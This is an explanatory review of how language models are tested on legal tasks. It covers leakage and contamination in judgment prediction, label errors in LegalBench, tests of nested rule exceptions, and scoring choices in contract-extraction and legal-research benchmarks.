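In most Chinese research, models predict the law articles, the charge and the prison term rather than the verdict, which would be trivial to predict because criminal courts in China convict nearly every defendant. CAIL2018, a dataset of more than 2.6 million criminal cases, made this the standard task. Its fact descriptions come from the judgments, so the court already knew the charge when it wrote them.

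Even within this setup, prison terms are much harder to predict than charges, as Yang and colleagues' two scores for the same cases show. The facts of a theft usually point to a few possible charges, but a prison term can be almost any number of months and also depends on how severe the court tends to be.

Researchers also decide how finely to divide the outcomes. If a study has the outcomes "win", "loss" and "settlement" and then counts settlements as losses, every correct answer stays correct, and every confusion between loss and settlement becomes correct too. Accuracy can't fall, but the task has become easier and the baseline has risen. One way to compare tasks with different baselines is to ask what share of the baseline's errors the model removes:

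$$\text{share of errors removed} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The table applies this to the best accuracy in four tests. The US figures come from *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026), and the French figures come from Ovcharov.

| What the model was shown | Possible outcomes | Best accuracy | Baseline | Errors removed |
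|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, facts from final judgments, 2019 | 2 | 92% | 58% | 81% |
| European Court of Human Rights, early documents, 2019 | 2 | 67% | 58% | 22% |
| US civil courts, filings before the outcome | 3 | 61% | 45% | 29% |
| French courts, facts from final decisions | 7 | 44% | 32% | 18% |

The US forecasts are less accurate than the European ones but remove more of the baseline's errors. The French result is the lowest, even though the models read facts that courts had written up in finished decisions. Most of those cases come from the Cour de cassation, which reviews whether lower courts applied the law correctly and doesn't decide the facts again, so the facts section is little help in predicting the outcome.

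Lera and colleagues' study is probably the best large test of real forecasting. It covers 102,721 US civil cases, with a new forecast at each filing based only on what was on the record by then. A language model turns the documents into data about the parties, the claims and the evidence. A conventional statistical model then makes the forecast, so the results don't show how well a language model would forecast on its own. The researchers trained the statistical model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%.

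In the same study, 95% to 97% of forecasts were correct when the system gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, which happened for about one document in twenty. Such forecasts could be very useful to a litigant who gets one. But a vendor could truthfully quote 97% for this system, so a reader has to ask what share of cases an accuracy figure covers. Adding the text of the filings, similar past cases and the records of judges and law firms raised overall accuracy only from 58% to 61%, with no gain in the most uncertain cases.

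Better legal reasoning may not close the gap either, because judges don't always do what the law seems to require. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an invented car accident case, used in an earlier experiment with 61 US federal judges, in which the question was which of two states' laws applied. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time. If the reference labels had been the judges' own rulings, GPT-5's answers would have scored about 52%. This is one hypothetical case, and part of it depended on a flexible standard that arguably left the judges some discretion. Still, the same answers can score very differently depending on whether a test measures how correctly a model applies the law or how well it predicts courts.

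### Outcome-revealing phrases in UK employment cases

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) tried to measure leakage within court-written text. They used 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers, and split them into 33,158 claims, such as unfair dismissal or unpaid wages. The language model DeepSeek read the judgments and labelled 32,030 claims for training. A human expert, who also had access to the full judgments, labelled the other 1,128 for testing.

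Each claim was labelled a win, a loss or "other", which included cases where the tribunal asked for more evidence. Settled and withdrawn claims counted as losses, so a worker who settled for a good sum is recorded as having lost. Wins made up 39.5% of all claims, losses 48.8% and other outcomes 11.7%.

The models that made the predictions were given a summary of the facts, averaging about 80 words or word fragments, and a few words describing the claim, but not the judgment itself. Language models had written both the summaries and the descriptions from the judgments, and the prompt for the summaries was meant to exclude outcomes. At least one of two annotators still found that the text revealed the outcome in 289 of the test claims, about a quarter.

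Watson and colleagues then had DeepSeek flag which of the 5,000 three-word phrases used by their best classifier might reveal a result. It flagged 200, including "claimant failed to". The table shows how the classifier performed with and without them. The last row is calculated from the overall shares of wins, losses and other outcomes.

| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Best classifier, all phrases | 0.623 |
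| Trained again without the 200 phrases | 0.616 |
| Trained with all phrases, 200 removed from the test claims | 0.609 |
| Classifier that sees only the 200 phrases | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek, five solved examples in the prompt | 0.54 |
| Human experts with the same summaries | about 0.51 |
| DeepSeek, no examples | 0.47 |
| Always "loss" | about 0.22 |

The result for the 200 phrases alone supports the leakage criticism. A program given only 4% of the phrases in a case beats both the experts and DeepSeek, so a model can beat lawyers on this test without analysing the facts. Most of the conventional classifiers also did better on the claims that annotators had flagged than on the others.

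But when Watson and colleagues removed those phrases and retrained the classifier, its score fell by only 0.65 points. If leakage through the phrases had been the main source of the score, it should have fallen much further. The researchers conclude that court-written text is still usable for prediction research if someone audits it for leaks. On 1,128 claims, both this drop and the 1.4-point drop when they removed the phrases only from the test claims could be noise.

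Both conclusions depend on the list of 200 phrases, which is unreliable. A law professor and a doctoral candidate independently checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 22 (73%). DeepSeek's labels matched the doctoral candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

Errors in the list could make either score misleading. One of the flagged phrases was "unauthorised deduction from", which the classifier associated with wins. But a worker can claim an unauthorised deduction from wages before any hearing, so the phrase may identify a type of claim that often succeeds. To the extent that the list contains such phrases, the score of 0.561 overstates how well a classifier can predict outcomes from leaks alone. The list could also have missed phrases that do reveal the outcome. In that case the retrained classifier was still using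 leaks, and its score of 0.616 overstates how well it would forecast. The study shows that a few suspicious phrases can produce a respectable score, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model would do with a real claim form.

The comparison with human experts also needs care, because the experts had not studied 32,030 labelled outcomes, as the classifier had, and so had less chance to learn how often each type of claim succeeds. They were doctoral students in law who specialised in employment law, and their instructions suggested about a minute and a half per claim. DeepSeek without examples also lacked such training, and it did slightly worse than the experts. The masking experiments used only the phrase classifier, so they don't show how much a large language model relies on leaked phrases.

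### What a client leaves out

A person asking a chatbot for advice usually gives it much less information than a court's findings of fact contain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, tested how much this matters with 432 Chinese civil judgments. For each case, they made two versions of a conversation between a client and a lawyer, one with the decisive facts and one without them. The model then had to predict whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the client's claims.

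They scored the predictions with quadratic weighted kappa. If $O_{ij}$ is the number of claims with court outcome $i$ and predicted outcome $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance, then

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

On this measure, as with Cohen's kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, but confusing "supported" with "dismissed" counts four times as much as confusing either with "partly supported". In a third condition, the model started from the incomplete account but could question a simulated client for up to three rounds.

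| Model | Incomplete account | Incomplete, then questions | Complete account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |
| Average of all ten models | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

On average, the models scored about 31% lower with the incomplete account than with the complete one. The paper's headline figure of 23.84% is the drop after the models had asked questions. Asking questions helped eight of the ten models, but only when the questions brought out the missing facts. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 after such questions and 0.386 after others, which was lower than its score without any questions.

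The gap is probably larger than it would be with typical clients, because the researchers removed the facts that mattered most, and legal experts checked that no firm conclusion was possible without them. Real clients omit facts more randomly. In a small pilot, eight students without legal training wrote up cases from memory and included 68.1% of the key details, compared with 86.6% for eight law students. The simulated client was also fully cooperative, so the scores after questioning may be too high.

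Zhang and colleagues built the complete account from the court's findings, so even that condition is retrospective classification, and the score of 0.646 is weak evidence of how well Claude Opus 5 could forecast a pending case. The comparison between columns is more reliable because each model was tested on the same cases and possible outcomes in every column.

### Decisions the model may already have read

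Even when a case description doesn't leak the outcome, the model may not be making a real prediction, because the decision may have been in its training data. Courts publish their judgments online, and journalists and lawyers write about the important ones. Having test items or their answers in the training data is called contamination. With contamination, the parties' names may be enough for the model to reproduce the outcome.

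In an experiment in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a model had to forecast the result of an American disability benefits appeal as if the court had not yet ruled. The model predicted the result correctly and with complete certainty, but its reasoning cited the ruling itself, issued about two weeks after the supposed forecast date. When the researchers blocked later court records, the probability moved from 0 to 0.15. Such cases may not be typical. On average, legal prediction showed less of this leakage than the study's other forecasting tasks, mostly because the models relied on precedent and procedural history from years before the decision.

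*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that in early experiments with the European Court of Human Rights, models had memorised cases, especially widely discussed ones. A test built from landmark decisions will therefore tend to overstate a model's accuracy more than one built from routine decisions.

Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so researchers use indirect tests, such as changing the names in a case. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) did this for a multiple-choice test in which models pick the correct legal holding of a cited US case from five options. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly 74.4% of the time, against 20% by chance, so it had clearly learned about many of the cases in training. Replacing the real names and citations with invented ones lowered the accuracy of the specialised decision models in the study by only 0.5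 to 2.2 points. So even when a model has memorised a case, it may not need that memory to answer. The result may not apply to predicting who wins, where the input often contains much less of the answer.

Another method checks whether a model recognises the test items. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), models had to pick the original wording of items from a tax law dataset out of several options. If a model picks the original more often than it would by chance, this suggests that the dataset was in its training data. The method can show that a model has seen an item, but not how much that raised the model's score.

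The most direct test for memorisation compares a model's accuracy on cases published before and after its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing new. The model can't have memorised decisions published after that date, so a sharp drop in accuracy on them suggests that it memorised earlier ones. Kapoor and colleagues cite an example from programming in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy competition problems from before its 2021 cutoff and none out of ten recent ones.

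A drop in accuracy can have other causes, such as a change in the law or in the kinds of case that reach the court. Comparing several models with different training cutoffs on the same cases is therefore a better test. If memorisation is responsible, accuracy should drop more for models that could have been trained on only the earlier decisions than for models that could have been trained on both groups.

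Ovcharov ran this comparison on the European court documents, using decisions from up to 2023 and decisions from 2025 onwards. All nine models scored 0.3 to 3.0 points lower on the newer decisions. Two of them, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, have published cutoffs before 2025, so their training data can't include any of the newer decisions. They lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, no more than the others. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the most recent models, lost the most.

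This is mildly reassuring, but the test combined all the tasks in the benchmark, and in several of them the answer appears in the documents, so a model can get it right without relying on memory. The French outcome task would be a better test for memorisation, and an effect there might not show up in the combined figure.

Tests on recent cases also go out of date quickly. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* used 30 recent cases to limit contamination, but the model's cutoff of 31 August 2025 was already later than some of them. Readers can check for this overlap if a paper gives the decision dates and each model's cutoff. When the top-scoring model is the only one whose training data could include the test cases, part of its lead may come from having seen them in training.

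## Sorting legal text, applying rules and extracting facts

Many legal tasks require working out an answer from a text the model can read, rather than predicting what a court will do. Examples include deciding whether a clause allows an audit, whether an applicant qualifies under a set of rules, or who won a case that is already over. Scores on these tasks still vary widely. In 2023, GPT-4 scored at least 90% on *LegalBench*'s yes-or-no questions about statutory clauses, but only 47.8% on its multiple-choice questions about merger agreements.

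A few properties of the task probably explain most gaps of this kind. Choosing among nine categories is harder than choosing between two, especially if some of the nine are rare. An answer stated in the text is easier to get right than one the model has to infer. A long document contains more passages that look relevant. A rule whose exceptions have exceptions requires several correct steps in a row. Expert disagreement also lowers measured accuracy, because a model can't consistently match labels that a second lawyer would have set differently.

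### The spread within LegalBench

Lawyers, legal scholars and computer scientists assembled LegalBench's 162 tasks from 36 sources. Some tasks rework older datasets, others use data that scholars had coded by hand for their own research, and the rest are new. Of the 162 tasks, 112 are yes-or-no questions. The table shows GPT-4's average score for five types of reasoning, mostly measured as balanced accuracy.

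| Type | Example | Tasks | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Does the commercial code or the common law govern this contract? | 16 | 89.9% |
| Issue-spotting | Does this forum post raise a question about welfare benefits? | 16 | 82.9% |
| Rhetorical understanding | Does this sentence from a court opinion define a term? | 10 | 79.4% |
| Interpretation | Does this clause give a right to audit the other party? | 119 | 75.2% |
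| Rule recall | What are the four requirements for a class action in US federal courts? | 5 | 59.2% |

GPT-4's average is 31 points lower on the recall tasks, where the model has to know the rule, than on the conclusion tasks, where the prompt states the rule and the model only has to apply it. Some recall tasks also require free-text answers, so having to recall the rule may not explain the whole gap. Still, when a paper reports a high score for "legal reasoning", it is worth checking whether the prompt contained the law.

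A right conclusion doesn't guarantee a sound explanation either. In LegalBench, three models also explained their conclusions, and someone with legal training graded the explanations. GPT-3.5 averaged 78.0% on the conclusions, but only 58.5% of its explanations were free of errors, and 44.2% contained the inferences that connect the facts to the rule. For GPT-4, the figures were 89.9%, 82.2% and 79.7%. Scoring only the conclusions would have made the gap between the two models look much smaller.

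Accuracy varies the most on the interpretation tasks. GPT-4 averaged at least 88% on 38 tasks that each show one short contract clause. The three large commercial models averaged 74% to 75% on company disclosures of one to two pages. The 47.8% score on merger agreements is better than it looks, because those tasks often have more than two possible answers.

The effect of rare categories is clearest in the terms-of-service task, where always answering "Other" gives a balanced accuracy of about 11%. All 17 open models in the study scored between 0% and 15.3%, so few of them can have been good at identifying the eight categories that a consumer lawyer would care about.

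LegalBench leaves out much of what makes legal work difficult, including long documents and questions on which reasonable lawyers differ. It mostly covers US law. Because 119 of its 162 tasks test interpretation, a simple average over tasks mainly measures how well a model reads contract clauses, privacy policies and similar documents.

### What keeps the best models below 90%

On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* compared 149 models. Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. GPT 5, from August 2025, scored 86.02%, so the leader makes only about 18% fewer errors than a model more than a year old. The top 38 models are within 4.5 points of each other, and newer versions don't always score higher. Grok 4.7 scored 84.39%, below Grok 4.6 at 86.31%.

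Scores that bunch together like this suggest a ceiling, which could come from hard tasks or wrong labels. The cause can't be identified from the average alone. LegalBench has 34 tasks on merger agreements, and a model that scored 64% on those and 95% on everything else would average 88.5%. A model that answered every question correctly would also score 88.5% if 11.5% of the benchmark's labels were wrong.

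Some of LegalBench's labels are at least debatable. One of its published examples is a clause that lets a company access an information system and "retrieve, analyze, download and use" all the data on it. The question is whether the clause gives a right to audit the other party's records to ensure compliance with the contract, and the reference label is "yes". A lawyer could reasonably answer "no", since the clause is about using the data and doesn't mention compliance.

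*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined suspicious items in general-purpose benchmarks and found many that, like this one, have no single best answer. Other items had wrong labels copied from older datasets. The most common problem was that the label followed from how the researchers had constructed the item, even when another answer was better. LegalBench could have all of these problems, because its team turned long annotated documents into short yes-or-no items.

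Sorting sentences from court opinions is especially prone to disagreement, because one sentence can both state a rule and apply it. *LAMUS* used a GPT model to flag sentences where the model's label differed from the human one, then checked those sentences by hand in context. This cut the number of mislabelled sentences by nearly a fifth. The method takes little effort, but it tends to miss labelling errors that the model also makes, and those errors raise the scores of similar models.

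A more direct test is to re-label the items that the best models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) did something similar for a deliberately difficult image benchmark, and found that 42% to 48% of the five best models' errors fell on images flagged as mislabelled. This shows how much of a leading model's apparent error can come from the labels, but the figure doesn't apply to LegalBench, because more than a third of the images in the other benchmark had wrong labels.

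Results on individual tasks suggest that difficulty or ambiguity varies a lot even within one dataset. *Confidently Wrong* re-ran nine LegalBench tasks in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got all 71 items right in a task on whether a confidentiality agreement requires notice before a legally compelled disclosure. They got 84% and 85% of 55 items right in a task on whether confidential information must be explicitly identified, which used the same collection of agreements. Either the second question is harder or its labels are less reliable, and only lawyers re-reading the missed items could determine which explanation is correct.

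An unsuitable prompt can also lower a score. Across the nine tasks, GPT-5.4 answered only 62.7% of 949 items correctly, compared with 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. When asked whether clauses contained a promise not to sue, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" for 304 of 308, although only about half did. When the researchers removed the solved examples from the prompt, its accuracy on half of the 308 clauses rose from 53.9% to 92.9%. Vals AI lists GPT 5.4 at 86.04% on LegalBench. If a strong model scores near 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task, the first thing to check is how often it answered "yes".

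Labels and difficulty probably both contribute to the ceiling, in unknown proportions. An accuracy of 88% therefore doesn't mean that the model misjudges one legal question in eight, and a lead of 0.05 points is meaningless.

### Exceptions to exceptions

*Confidently Wrong* tries to isolate one source of difficulty, which is how deeply a rule's exceptions are nested. Its publisher, Aethis, develops a competing product in which a language model translates rules into code and a conventional program then applies them. The researchers gave each model the text of the rules and a structured list of facts, and asked it to decide whether a person qualified or a claim was covered. The 225 scenarios cover four sets of rules.

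One set is an invented law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in any case (D). An applicant meets this requirement if

$$A \lor (B \land \neg C) \lor D$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence meets it through D alone. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, apparently because they treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age.

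Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven of the 68 spacecraft scenarios, and when the researchers ran each of those scenarios ten times, all 70 answers were wrong. Every error in the March tests was a rejection of someone who qualified or of a claim that the policy covered. The table shows accuracy by depth, with an arrow where the researchers tested again in April.

| Rules | Levels | Scenarios | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
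|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK citizenship: knowledge test | 1 | 56 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| UK citizenship: English language | 2 | 43 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spacecraft crews (invented) | 3 | 68 | 100% | 89.7% → 98.5% | 91.2% → 88.2% |
| Construction insurance (invented) | 5 | 58, then 74 | 96.6% → 100% | 100% (April only) | 97.3% (April only) |

The smaller GPT-5-mini became less accurate as depth increased, scoring 100%, 97.7% and 75.0% on the first three sets. The larger models fit this pattern less well. In April, both Claude models did better on the five-level insurance rules than on the three-level spacecraft rules. The sets also differ in ways other than depth. The researchers wrote some of the spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed, which makes that set harder than its depth suggests.

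At least one of the insurance errors involved a threshold rather than the depth of the exceptions. The policy doesn't cover damage that builders cause just to reach a defective part. Projects worth at least £100 million are covered for this damage unless the defect is in the design, and projects worth at least £500 million are covered even then. In March, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected a claim on a project worth exactly £500 million but accepted an otherwise identical claim at £800 million, which shows that it could follow the whole chain of exceptions.

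By April the strongest models had nearly perfect scores on the test. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer version, got every spacecraft and insurance scenario right. The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios, and four model configurations each got between 18 and 20 right. Three of the four wrongly approved the same claim, which falls into a gap in the policy's cover. With only 20 scenarios, the differences between the models could be due to chance.

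The improvement applies when the facts are already listed clearly. In real cases, someone first has to establish them from forms, letters and interviews, and *Confidently Wrong* didn't test that step.

Two corrections in the paper show how fragile results from small tests are. An early version reported 27% accuracy for GPT-5.3 on 11 insurance scenarios, but the test software had cut off some answers and counted them as errors. The corrected figure is 64%. A very low score for a capable model is a reason to look for empty or truncated answers. The researchers also withdrew a finding that GPT-5.4 scored 64% on the same scenarios when set to reason only briefly, because a repeat test gave 100%. With only 11 scenarios, each answer changes the accuracy by about nine percentage points.

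Aethis's own program scored 100% on all four sets, but the reference labels follow the same formal rules that the program executes, so a perfect score is close to guaranteed. The LegalBench tasks are a fairer comparison because other people set the labels. The program, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracting the facts, got 94.8% of the 949 items right on them, compared with 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. Most of the difference came from three tasks the researchers had chosen because the rules suited their program. On the six tasks they drew at random, the program's lead over either Claude model wasn't statistically significant.

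### Outcomes that the judgment states

Reading the result from a finished judgment is much easier than applying a complicated rule, so scores of 99% are credible. *Case Law as Data* (Zambrano, 2024) tested two open models on 400 rulings of French appeal courts, 100 for each of four kinds of dispute. The models had to report what the trial court had decided and what the appeal court then ruled. Accuracy ranged from 91% to 99% for Llama 3 70B and from 69% to 97% for the older Mixtral 8x7B, depending on the kind of dispute, the outcome and the prompt.

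These rulings suit the task well because they follow a standard structure, with the earlier proceedings near the beginning and the decision at the end. To stay within a usage limit, Zambrano gave the models only the first and last 2,000 characters of each ruling, which also removed most of the arguments that might have caused errors. High accuracy here means that the models can find a stated answer, as with Ovcharov's court documents.

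The next table shows the results for the shorter of two prompts, along with the majority-class baseline.

| Dispute and court | Baseline | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric commitment, trial | 90% | 85% | 98% |
| Psychiatric commitment, appeal | 81% | 93% | 99% |
| Detention of migrants, trial | 75% | 75% | 92% |
| Detention of migrants, appeal | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| Wrongful dismissal, trial | 53% | 87% | 95% |
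| Wrongful dismissal, appeal | 88% | 92% | 98% |
| Workplace harassment, trial | 56% | 96% | 95% |
| Workplace harassment, appeal | 65% | 89% | 92% |

Trial judges had extended 90 of the 100 psychiatric commitments, so a model that always answered "extended" would score 90%. Mixtral scored 85%, below that baseline. With the longer prompt, Llama 3 scored 91% but misread three of the ten releases. A researcher using it to study how often judges release patients would get a badly distorted answer despite its overall accuracy.

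Llama 3 was more accurate on the appeal outcome than on the trial outcome in three of the four kinds of dispute. The appeal court announces its ruling at the end, while the trial court's decision may appear only in the case history. In harassment appeals, Llama 3 made eight errors with each prompt, and in seven of them it reported an award where the reference label was a rejection. Zambrano attributes the remaining errors to poor-quality documents. Since Zambrano labelled all 400 rulings alone, some of those errors could also come from incorrect labels or from rulings that don't fit a yes-or-no label.

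Zambrano also quotes accuracies of 93% for Claude 2, 87% for Claude 3 Opus and 73% for GPT-3.5 from other work. These figures come from three studies with different tasks (identifying summary judgments, sorting cases by topic and labelling passages of legal text), so they don't show that the newer Claude model is worse. A Canadian study reported 99% for extracting outcomes from Federal Court decisions on whether to postpone a deportation. That task resembles Zambrano's, and the figure is plausible, although Zambrano thinks how the study checked its results needs more scrutiny.

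### Why two contract studies disagree

Finding clauses in a contract is also an extraction task, but models score lower on it. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 commercial contracts from CUAD, a dataset that law students labelled under the supervision of experienced lawyers. For each of 41 clause types, such as a cap on liability or a ban on competing, the model received the whole contract and had to return the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". GPT 4.1 mini had the highest F1, at 0.644. *Better Call GPT* (2024), a study from the legal software company Onit, reported a higher F-score of 0.87 for spotting legal issues in contracts, but a lower score for locating the relevant text.

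ContractEval counts an answer as a true positive only if it covers the whole passage that the annotators marked, and as a miss if it leaves out any part. In about 70% of the items, the contract doesn't contain the clause in question, and any text returned for it is a false positive.

Liu and colleagues report F1 and also F2, a variant that gives recall more weight. Together the two scores are enough to recover the recall:

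$$\text{recall} = \frac{3}{5/F2 - 2/F1}$$

Precision then follows from the formula for F1, and the share of absent clauses gives the rate of false alarms. The two middle columns below come from this calculation, which assumes the researchers pooled all items before computing the scores. The last row shows a hypothetical program that always returns the entire contract.

| Model | F1 | Whole passage returned, clause present | Some text returned, clause absent | Wrongly answered "no related clause" |
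|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 0.641 | 69% | 20% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 62% | 32% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 71% | 49% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.530 | 41% | 6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 31% | 85% | 0.0% |
| Returns the whole contract | 0.46 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

How models handle absent clauses largely decides their ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned the complete passage slightly more often than GPT 4.1 did, but its F1 is 14 points lower because it returned text for about half of the clauses that weren't there. It would have ranked above GPT 4.1 on a test with only clauses that are present. Gemma 3 4B returned something in nearly every case, whether or not the clause existed, which is why its rate of wrong "no related clause" answers was zero, a result Liu and colleagues call impressive.

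The hypothetical program scores higher than nine of the 19 models on F1, and its F2 of about 0.68 equals the best model's. But it would be useless to a lawyer, who would still have to read the whole contract. ContractEval guards against this by separately measuring overlap, which is the number of words that the answer and the marked passage share, divided by the number of words that appear in either. GPT 4.1 averaged 0.47 on this measure where a clause was present, and the program would score close to zero. F1 and F2 under a rule of full coverage are therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how much surplus text the model returned.

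How answers are scored explains a good part of the gap to *Better Call GPT*. When a clause was present, GPT 4.1 returned some text in 93% of cases but the complete passage in only 69%. If any returned text counted as spotting the clause, the same answers would have an F1 of about 0.77 instead of 0.64, which closes more than half of the gap to 0.87. Whether the stricter score is fairer depends on the use. A lawyer who will read the clause in context mainly needs to know that it exists, but someone copying clauses into a summary needs the full text.

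LegalBench can be used to check this because 38 of its tasks also come from CUAD. In these tasks, the model sees a single clause and answers yes or no, and GPT-4's balanced accuracy averaged at least 88%. GPT 4.1's results on whole contracts correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 75% under the full-coverage rule and about 86% if any returned text counts. Searching a whole contract, which can run to 301,000 characters, may therefore be less of an obstacle than returning exactly the passage that the annotators marked. This comparison is rough because the models and the mix of items differ.

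An F-score of 0.87 also means little without the share of items that contain an issue. If that share is $s$, a program that always reports an issue has

$$F1 = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

A model that marks every item as containing an issue gets an F-score of 0.46 when 30% of the items contain one, as in ContractEval, 0.67 when half do, and 0.87 when 77% do. If most items in a study contain an issue, a model can therefore get a high F-score even if it can barely recognise when an issue is absent.

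Reported accuracy also depends on which clause types a test includes. GPT 4.1 mini had an F1 of around 0.9 for the governing law and the names of the parties, which nearly every commercial contract states in standard wording. Its F1 was close to zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice period for ending a renewal. These clauses are rarer, and missing one can be expensive. The same model would have a much higher average on a test limited to common clauses. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the models, and doing so might have improved the results on rare clauses.

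The two studies also took their reference labels from different people. *Better Call GPT* used senior lawyers' answers as the reference and compared its models with junior lawyers on the same contracts. CUAD's annotators were students with 70 to 100 hours of training. Lawyers' time is the main constraint on better labels, and one estimate puts the cost of annotating about 500 contracts at $2 million. Liu and colleagues conclude that the best models approach the level of junior legal assistants, but they did not test any assistants. A competent junior might not score far above 0.64 either under a rule that rejects an answer for leaving out part of a marked passage.

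## Writing legal answers, with and without sources

Open-ended legal questions produce some of the lowest scores in current tests, and all-pass grading is only part of the reason. To answer one, a model has to find the statutes and cases that govern it and check that they are still good law. If they conflict, the model has to work out which applies. Then it has to write an answer that includes everything the client needs. Most classification and extraction tests skip the search because researchers have already put the relevant text in the prompt.

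Legal Research Bench, which Drozdov and colleagues built at Vals AI, tests the whole process. Its results show fairly well which parts cause problems.

### How Legal Research Bench works

Fifteen practising US attorneys wrote and reviewed the 413 questions, and each question took about four hours of attorney time. They invented the facts so that a model couldn't answer by repeating the outcome of a real case. In one published example, a finance company buys two refrigerated trailers from the manufacturer to lease to a Virginia haulage company. The compressors fail after four months, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt before honouring its warranty. Under the lease, the payments are "absolute and unconditional". Can the haulage company stop paying, and is the finance company responsible for the defects? The question falls under Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which has special rules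 for leases where the lessor only provides the money. A complete answer has to meet 12 criteria.

Each of the 13 models worked as an agent, choosing its own next step. It could search the web and a database of US court opinions, read the pages it found, and query documents it had saved. The time limit was three hours per question, but 95% of runs ended within about 50 minutes. An answer passed only if it met every criterion, and an answer with a broken or misleading link also failed.

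The judge, GPT-5.4, also misgrades some whole answers. It agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict on 39 of 45 answers, close to the attorneys' own level of agreement. With so few answers, the true agreement rate could be from about 74% to 94%. The judge wrongly failed criteria slightly more often than it wrongly passed them, so the published scores are probably a little low.

### What search tools add

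Drozdov and colleagues also had every model answer in a single reply, without tools. The table shows the results for seven of the 13 models and the average for all 13.

| Model | All-pass, tools | All-pass, no tools | Weighted pass, tools | Weighted pass, no tools | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 8.7% | 85.4% | 63.0% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 6.8% | 83.4% | 57.9% | 67 |
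| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 7.3% | 85.6% | 58.0% | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.2% | 3.4% | 82.7% | 50.3% | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.8% | 6.5% | 75.4% | 60.8% | 22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 2.9% | 75.3% | 48.4% | 112 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 2.2% | 68.0% | 42.6% | 94 |
| Average of all 13 | 27.2% | 4.7% | 78.8% | 53.2% | 52 |

Without looking anything up, Claude Opus 4.8 earned almost two thirds of the available credit (weighted pass) but answered only one question in twelve fully correctly (all-pass). With tools, its weighted pass score rose by about a third, while its all-pass score was nearly five times as high. How much search appears to help therefore depends heavily on the metric.

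On both metrics, the weakest model with tools beat the strongest model without them. So when two papers report very different scores for legal research, it makes sense to check whether the models could search before asking which model was better. Choosing a model based on a test without tools may also lead to the wrong choice, since Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fourth on all-pass without tools but tenth with them.

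Drozdov and colleagues point out that the strongest models lost the most without tools, and infer that these models' advantage comes from finding and reading sources rather than from memorised law. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model with a higher score has more points to lose. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 34 points on all-pass and GPT-5.4-mini scored only 12.6 with tools, but both lost about four fifths of their score. The pattern also does not hold on weighted pass, where GLM-5.2 lost 32 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 22.

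The comparison also changes more than access to sources, because a model with tools can work in many steps, while the model without them had to answer at once. And since the rubrics specify which authorities an answer must cite, a model that writes its citations from memory is at a disadvantage even when it has the law right. Some of the drop may therefore come from problems with citation rather than with knowledge of the law. The broken-link rule can't explain the whole drop, because weighted pass, which only counts criteria, fell by 26 points on average.

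### Which questions the models fail

Answers most often fail because they leave something out, and the risk grows with the number of things an answer has to include. The models met every criterion 41.8% of the time on questions with six or fewer criteria, and 15.2% of the time on questions with thirteen or more. This is partly because an answer passes only if it meets every criterion, so each additional one is another chance to fail, though questions with long rubrics may also be harder.

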